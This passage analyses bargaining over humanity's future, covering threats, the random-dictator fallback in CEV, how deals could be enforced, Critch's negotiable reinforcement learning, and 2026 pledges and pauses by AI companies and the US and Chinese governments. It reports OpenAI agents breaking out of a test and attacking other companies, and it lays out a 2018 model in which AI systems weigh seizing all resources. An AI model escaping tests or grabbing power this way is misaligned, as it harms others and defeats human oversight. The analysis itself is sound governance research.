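Moorhouse and MacAskill describe similar opportunities in the Forethought essay discussed earlier. One group might care only about the Milky Way and another might want as much total happiness as possible anywhere. If the first group ran the Milky Way and the second ran all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

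Similar values don't always make a bargain easier. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob each want everyone to worship a different god, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, because nobody can worship both gods at once. A disagreement over who should live in the future might leave room for a deal like the one with Claudia. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who want AI successors with radically different values. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, and the thread raises the possibility of a trade over what comes afterwards.

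Groups can also gain by jointly funding things they all value, as with the charitable funds described earlier. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies this reasoning to future people who care a little about goods such as an end to factory farming but care more about private goods.

A few groups would rather gamble for everything than split it. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. Sacred values, such as a claim to a holy place, are a more familiar obstacle to trade. Offering people money to give one up seems to make them less willing to compromise, although they may concede one sacred value in return for another.

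### What a good compromise needs

Even a deal that benefits both sides may never happen. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of gun control or abortion could agree to give some of the money they spend opposing each other to a cause they both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation that did this. He suggests some possible reasons: each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, their work may not cancel exactly, and donors may care more about showing which side they are on.

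Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such deals easier, because vast numbers of AI delegates could search for trades using few resources compared with the gains. But they set a higher standard for success than the groups in these examples do. They ask whether trade would produce most of the value the future could have, according to whichever moral view is correct, and they think the answer depends on several conditions.

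Nobody will bargain for the correct view unless someone with power holds it. It could be enough for very few people to hold it, perhaps one in a million, but if only a handful of people control advanced AI, perhaps none of them will. A share of the resources also has to be enough to satisfy the correct view. If its holders and other powerful groups all value resources linearly, trade may achieve little more than each group would by spending its own share separately.

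The rules for making decisions also matter, because a majority could ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority would lose almost nothing by allowing it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to bans on psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider bans on the best goods money can buy.

Groups may also do better to bargain early. Most people could get nearly everything they want from modest amounts of ordinary goods, so a bargain made today might satisfy them with few resources. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wishes may be for things they always want more of, and those wishes are harder to satisfy. Early on, the groups also have the most to lose from a race.

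### How threats can destroy the gains

In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas someone making a threat offers not to do something they might never have considered otherwise. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would think the world better if Alice had never been involved.

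Threats can get a group a better deal because they move the disagreement point. In the opening example, suppose the weaker group prepares a sabotage campaign that would cut what the stronger group expects to get in a race from 0.56 to 0.36, without changing what the weaker group expects. The Nash bargain then gives the weaker group 0.39 of the future instead of 0.29, even though the threat has produced nothing of value. Each group therefore has a reason to prepare ways of hurting its rivals, and a group that refuses to do this on principle will get worse deals.

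Sometimes a threat will fail and the group that made it will carry it out. This could be disastrous if harm takes fewer resources to produce than good. If groups spend 99% of their resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe.

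Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most of the moral views they considered are vulnerable to threats, and that it would be worth trying hard to prevent them, even at a great sacrifice. They aren't sure that groups would accept a legal system that could prevent threats, or that it would last. There is little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

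### A random dictator as the fallback

Groups might try to keep power and threats out of the bargain by agreeing on an artificial disagreement point, the outcome that applies if negotiations fail. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen to decide everything looks fair. Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates representing different moral views bargain over what to do, originally used this fallback. One version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) adopted the model to settle disagreements between people.

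Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals people should give an AI, noticed that this gives extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if the other 99% would all be fully satisfied with one another's choices, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand that the AI use every resource as they wish, in return for not hurting anyone.

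Refusing to give in to threats doesn't solve this, because the 1% actually want to cause the suffering. It also doesn't help much if such people are very rare. A group of one in a million has the same leverage if the hell it would create is a million times as bad as the best future is good.

The result can be worse than losing the resources. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the lottery would be worth −9.01 to the other 99%, so they would prefer a guaranteed future with a lot of suffering to the lottery. Cederborg thinks that successfully building this version of CEV would have led to an outcome "massively worse than extinction". He points out that nobody noticed the flaw for more than a decade.

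Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 Arbital note, calling it more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

One remedy is a milder fallback, in which the AI does nothing if negotiations fail. The 1% could still refuse to agree, but they couldn't offer the others an escape from hell. This fallback would give more leverage to anyone who is happy with the world as it is, since they would lose least if negotiations failed.

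In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Whether the AI adopted a sadist's wish to torture Alice would then depend partly on Alice. But many ordinary wishes are also about other people. Parents have hopes for their children, and religious believers may want the whole community to keep a holy day. The rule would have to be strong enough to stop the sadist without letting everyone block everyone else's harmless wishes. It also wouldn't protect animals unless somebody represented them.

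The AI could instead ignore cruel wishes, as in the checks that Yudkowsky described for CEV. The groups would first have to agree on what counts as cruelty, though they might find this easier than agreeing on a good future.

### Who enforces the deal?

Suppose the two groups in the opening example agree on 0.71 and 0.29, and the stronger one then builds a safe and very powerful AI. The stronger group could now take everything, and the weaker group would have only a promise. If the weaker group foresees this, it may refuse to stop racing. Tomasik says all these trades depend on reliable ways to make and maintain them, and that this is hardest once a single faction has no opposition left.

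While power is still divided, the other parties can jointly enforce a deal if one breaks it. A 2018 online essay, *Defect or Cooperate*, describes ten hypothetical AI systems that are equally powerful, have incompatible goals, and each control a tenth of the resources. An AI that tries to seize everything either succeeds or loses all it has, while one that cooperates keeps its tenth unless another AI's attempt succeeds.

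| Chance that the others stop a defector | Expected share from cooperating | Expected share from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Cooperation is better only if the others can stop a defector at least 91% of the time. The essay points out that this threshold is pessimistic, since many goals are partly compatible and cooperation could be worth more than a tenth. But a reader doubted that anyone knows how to reliably disable a hostile AI, which the scheme depends on.

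The same reasoning applies to the bargain that gives the stronger group 0.71 and the weaker group 0.29. If a group loses everything when it tries to grab the whole and fails, the stronger group should keep the deal unless it thinks a grab has more than a 71% chance of working. The weaker group's threshold is only 29%, because it has less to lose. A generous share therefore gives a group some reason to keep the deal without outside enforcement, but no share short of everything will satisfy a group that is certain it can take the rest.

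This is another reason to settle the terms before anyone has a decisive lead. Tomasik similarly argues that it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone sends out the first probes, because inspectors who arrive in a distant galaxy would have nobody to protect them. He suggests putting members of every faction in each galaxy to keep one another in check, or sending the same agreed mixture everywhere so that nobody gains by expanding faster. On Earth, groups might likewise run one AI project jointly instead of each running its own and promising to share the results.

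Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove the need for trust. But rivals need to trust each other before they have superintelligence. If one group's AI is the first able to enforce contracts, that group controls enforcement, so the AI would have to be built to serve both sides.

### Building the bargain into the AI

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied how one machine could serve two owners with different goals and beliefs. His main example was two nations, allies or enemies, deciding whether to share an extremely powerful AI. He thought they would fall back on separate, competing systems unless sharing was attractive enough, and that easier bargaining would make agreement more likely.

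Critch proved that a machine that maximises a fixed weighted total of its two owners' goals can leave both worse off than they need to be if they have different beliefs. In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of value from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one.

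Suppose a robot must divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure it will see red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will see green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan because it is a bet that each expects to win. No fixed weighting of their utilities can produce a plan that is as good for both.

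In general, the machine has to judge each owner's interests using that owner's own beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine then observes. Suppose two states start with equal weights, and one gave a 90% chance to an event that the other gave a 30% chance. If the event happens, their weights become 75% and 25%, so the state with the more accurate beliefs gets more of what it wants. If the owners had the same beliefs, their weights would never change.

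One of the rivals over AI will lose the bet, and a state whose influence shrinks from 50% to 25% has good reason to try to get out of the deal, even if it signed willingly. Strongly diminishing returns would reduce this problem. If half a cake were worth 28 to Alice and to Bob instead of 20, for example, they would prefer to split it. States might also accept a less efficient deal that guarantees each a minimum share.

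Critch described his result as a start and listed what was missing. A machine that serves one owner and ignores the other can also be efficient in his sense, because nobody can help the ignored owner without making the favoured one worse off. The design therefore has to give each owner at least what it could get without a deal, which gives both a reason to exaggerate how well they would do without one. In the opening example, if the stronger group convinced its rival that it would win 90% of races instead of 80%, its Nash share would rise from 0.71 to 0.78. Critch also warned that an AI with a poor theory of how to handle copies or simulations of itself could be open to extortion.

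A follow-up, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), addressed the same problem of shifting priorities. The theory assumes that engineers can make a powerful AI pursue the goal its owners chose. They would also have to build the AI so that neither owner could change its goal alone, but both could correct it together if it went wrong. Even then, the bargain would hold only while the shared AI was stronger than anything one owner could build in secret, so the groups would still need to inspect each other.

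## What have AI developers and governments done when restraint had to be mutual?

A company that wants a slower race can slow down by itself, promise to slow down under certain conditions, or announce that everyone should. Slowing down alone requires a sacrifice, so a company that does it probably thinks the danger justifies it, or expects some other reward. The conditions on a promise show what the company is worried about. An announcement reveals very little, because even a company that plans to race wants its rivals to hold back. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about the stag hunt in 1990. In the illustrative trust dilemma with disaster risks of 25% and 45%, a company that races gets 0.75 if its rival holds back and 0.33 if the rival races too.

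### Promises with conditions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

A company that meant this promise would have an enmity of about zero towards a careful rival. In the illustrative model, where the risk is 10% if it stands aside and 30% if it joins the race, such a company gets 0.9 from standing aside and 0.7 from racing. The promise makes sense for a company that cares how AGI turns out but not who builds it. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI. If two leading companies made the same promise, each could see itself as the safety-conscious project and wait for the other to yield, as in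 Chicken. OpenAI is still competing. When Sam Altman endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, he promised to let in outside evaluators but did not promise to stand aside.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

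When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes more risk as its lead shrinks. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, none would pause in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in that version of the model. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals did would be more reassuring, but Anthropic made one and then withdrew it, so rivals have reason to doubt another such promise.

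Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. This promise holds whether or not Anthropic has a lead, but it depends on the company's beliefs, which rivals can't check.

### What companies did alone

OpenAI has paused several times without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI later said it had paused one type of training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model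 planned for October.

A company that has just had an accident may think its next step so risky that it would hold back whatever its rivals did, which would briefly put it in a Harmony game. It may also fear lawsuits and regulators. Either way, these pauses are good evidence that a leading company will give up weeks without a matching promise from its rivals, but they provide little evidence about whether it would give up a year.

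Mark Zuckerberg of Meta seems to think each company's own caution is enough. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He could be right if each company suffered all the harm from its mistakes, but much of the harm from an escaped AI would fall on other people. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay research on the next model.

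In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed, which was the company's main unilateral commitment. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Other evaluators get less. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, which conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission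 to publish. The same article described OpenAI's version as still a promise.

METR published its first findings under the new access three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In October, CNA had described the permitted redactions as limited to areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. For this assessment, however, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, although METR could disclose that redactions had been made.

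This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how fast Anthropic is moving and why, but the same details could help it catch up. An evaluator that sees everything and publishes only its conclusions partly solves this problem. But rivals then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

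Evaluators also don't slow anyone down. They tell rivals more about Anthropic, but tell Anthropic nothing more about its rivals. This could make the rivals more willing to hold back in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it might only show them that they could win by racing. Anthropic's decision to go first therefore makes sense if it thinks its rivals would rather hold back, or if it expects to benefit from openness.

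Amodei expects responsible practices to benefit the companies that adopt them. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. In the notation used earlier, recruits and customers who reward caution raise S, the payoff from holding back alone. If the effect is as strong as he claims, the game-theoretic models overestimate what a developer loses by being cautious alone, and Anthropic's caution is weaker evidence that it is making a sacrifice.

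### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools are meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

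The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't promise to do so, which made it easy for their employers to agree. The letter is still some evidence against a Deadlock, since people who would rather race whatever others did would have no use for that ability. It doesn't establish that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in a headline, because companies in a trust dilemma would want the ability too. If companies could verify each other's restraint but nobody could punish a breach, restraint could survive only in a trust dilemma, so those conditions would test which dilemma they are in.

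In his September essay, Amodei went further. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those dangers. After embedded evaluators, he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

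In November, he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even a small fear of this can undo an agreement between companies. Suppose two American companies are in the same trust dilemma, with an enmity of 0.8. If both hold back, each gets 0.8, or 0.15 if a foreign project races ahead and wins. A company that breaks the agreement beats everyone and gets 0.75. It therefore does better by breaking the agreement if it thinks the foreign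 project has more than about an 8% chance of overtaking them.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded to the September essay with "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding them could make pacing harder because it lengthens the delay between development and deployment.

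Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it might still become a focal point for responsible conduct because six of the leading companies accepted it at once.

Rivals would find some of these promises much easier to check than others.

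| Promise | When it applies | Could a rival detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safer project | when OpenAI judges that project close to AGI | hardly, since OpenAI makes the judgement |
| Anthropic may pause if its safeguards are inadequate | when it has a significant lead | partly, since companies hide their newest models |
| Anthropic will host embedded evaluators | now | yes, because METR can complain publicly |
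| The accord's signatories will use outside auditors | now | yes, if the companies name their auditors |

None of the four requires a company to stay below a particular speed.

### Safety or a cartel?

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour the company. On this view, the leading companies have found a respectable reason to stop competing, because slower progress would save them money and expensive safety requirements would keep smaller firms out.

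An invented example shows why their public statements can't settle the matter. Two companies share a market worth 100, and their AI is safe. Racing costs a company 30 and a normal pace costs 10. If they move at the same pace, they split the market evenly, so each earns 20 when both race and 40 when both hold back. A company that races alone takes 80% of the market and earns 50, leaving 10 for the other. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma even though the AI poses no danger. An agreement to slow down would raise each company's earnings from 20 to 40, but their customers would wait longer for better products.

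Competition law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, and American courts have been sceptical of appeals to safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Companies may also agree to slow down work that would protect the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case.

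Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Each company can invite evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, which may be one reason his plan starts there. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. Agreeing privately on a common limit to how fast they develop AI is much harder.

A company seeking investors might exaggerate how powerful its models are, but it also has reason to avoid a slowdown that would delay its revenue. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock market listing, and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

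A company's choices become more informative when safety and profit point in different directions:

- **Internal use:** a cartel would restrict what customers can buy. A company that fears recursive self-improvement should also restrict what its own researchers do with AI. Amodei's proposed speed limits would do this, but Musk's idea of withholding products would not.
- **Newcomers:** a cartel would want rules that keep new firms out. A company worried about safety should welcome any new firm that meets the same standards, and might help it to do so.
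- **Losing the lead:** a leader gains by freezing everyone in place. If Anthropic fell well behind and still supported the same limits, its motives would be easier to believe.
- **Unmatched costs:** OpenAI's pauses count in its favour here, because its competitors could keep working while it waited.

Anthropic's redactions fit both motives, since hiding research methods from competitors would slow a dangerous race and also protect Anthropic's business. Most of the companies probably have both. A slowdown that companies want partly for the money could still reduce the danger if a regulator could stop them from also fixing prices or holding back safety work.

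### Washington and Beijing

The US government has been clearer than the companies about not wanting to slow down. In late September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 16 November, three days before the two men met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

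Amodei also supports export controls, but because he wants the United States to use its lead to slow down safely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear lead can make the leader more willing to pause, but it makes the laggard less willing to keep to a mutual pause. Chip controls therefore make a mutual pause less attractive to China, and they improve safety only if the United States uses its lead to be more cautious, which Trump's remark suggests it won't do.

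China has responded by welcoming talks and objecting to the chip controls. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the chip controls the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

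The agreement to talk is some evidence against David Sacks's claim that China has already rejected slowing down, but a country gives up much less by agreeing to talk than by slowing down. Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both countries, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government referred to a dialogue on AI and promised an exchange in November.

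It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his account does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

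The military agreement extends one from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have their own reasons to keep machines from starting a war, so they probably give up little by following the rule for now, which makes the game close to Harmony. The rule may become harder to keep if automated forces win battles by reacting faster than humans can. Each government would also struggle to verify that the other was following it without inspecting secret command systems. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and it doesn't limit how capable either country's AI can become.

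The incident channel could be more useful because it addresses dangers to both governments. Bessent has said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Fear of a third party makes American companies less willing to hold back, but here it gives the two rival governments a reason to cooperate. A prompt warning could also stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

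Each government would like to be warned about the other's AI incidents but has reason not to report its own, since a report reveals its failures and perhaps its capabilities. Reciprocity is more likely here than in the race as a whole, because incidents happen repeatedly and no single report decides who wins. If one government hid an incident, the other might not warn it about the next one.

In early November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo suggests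 that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
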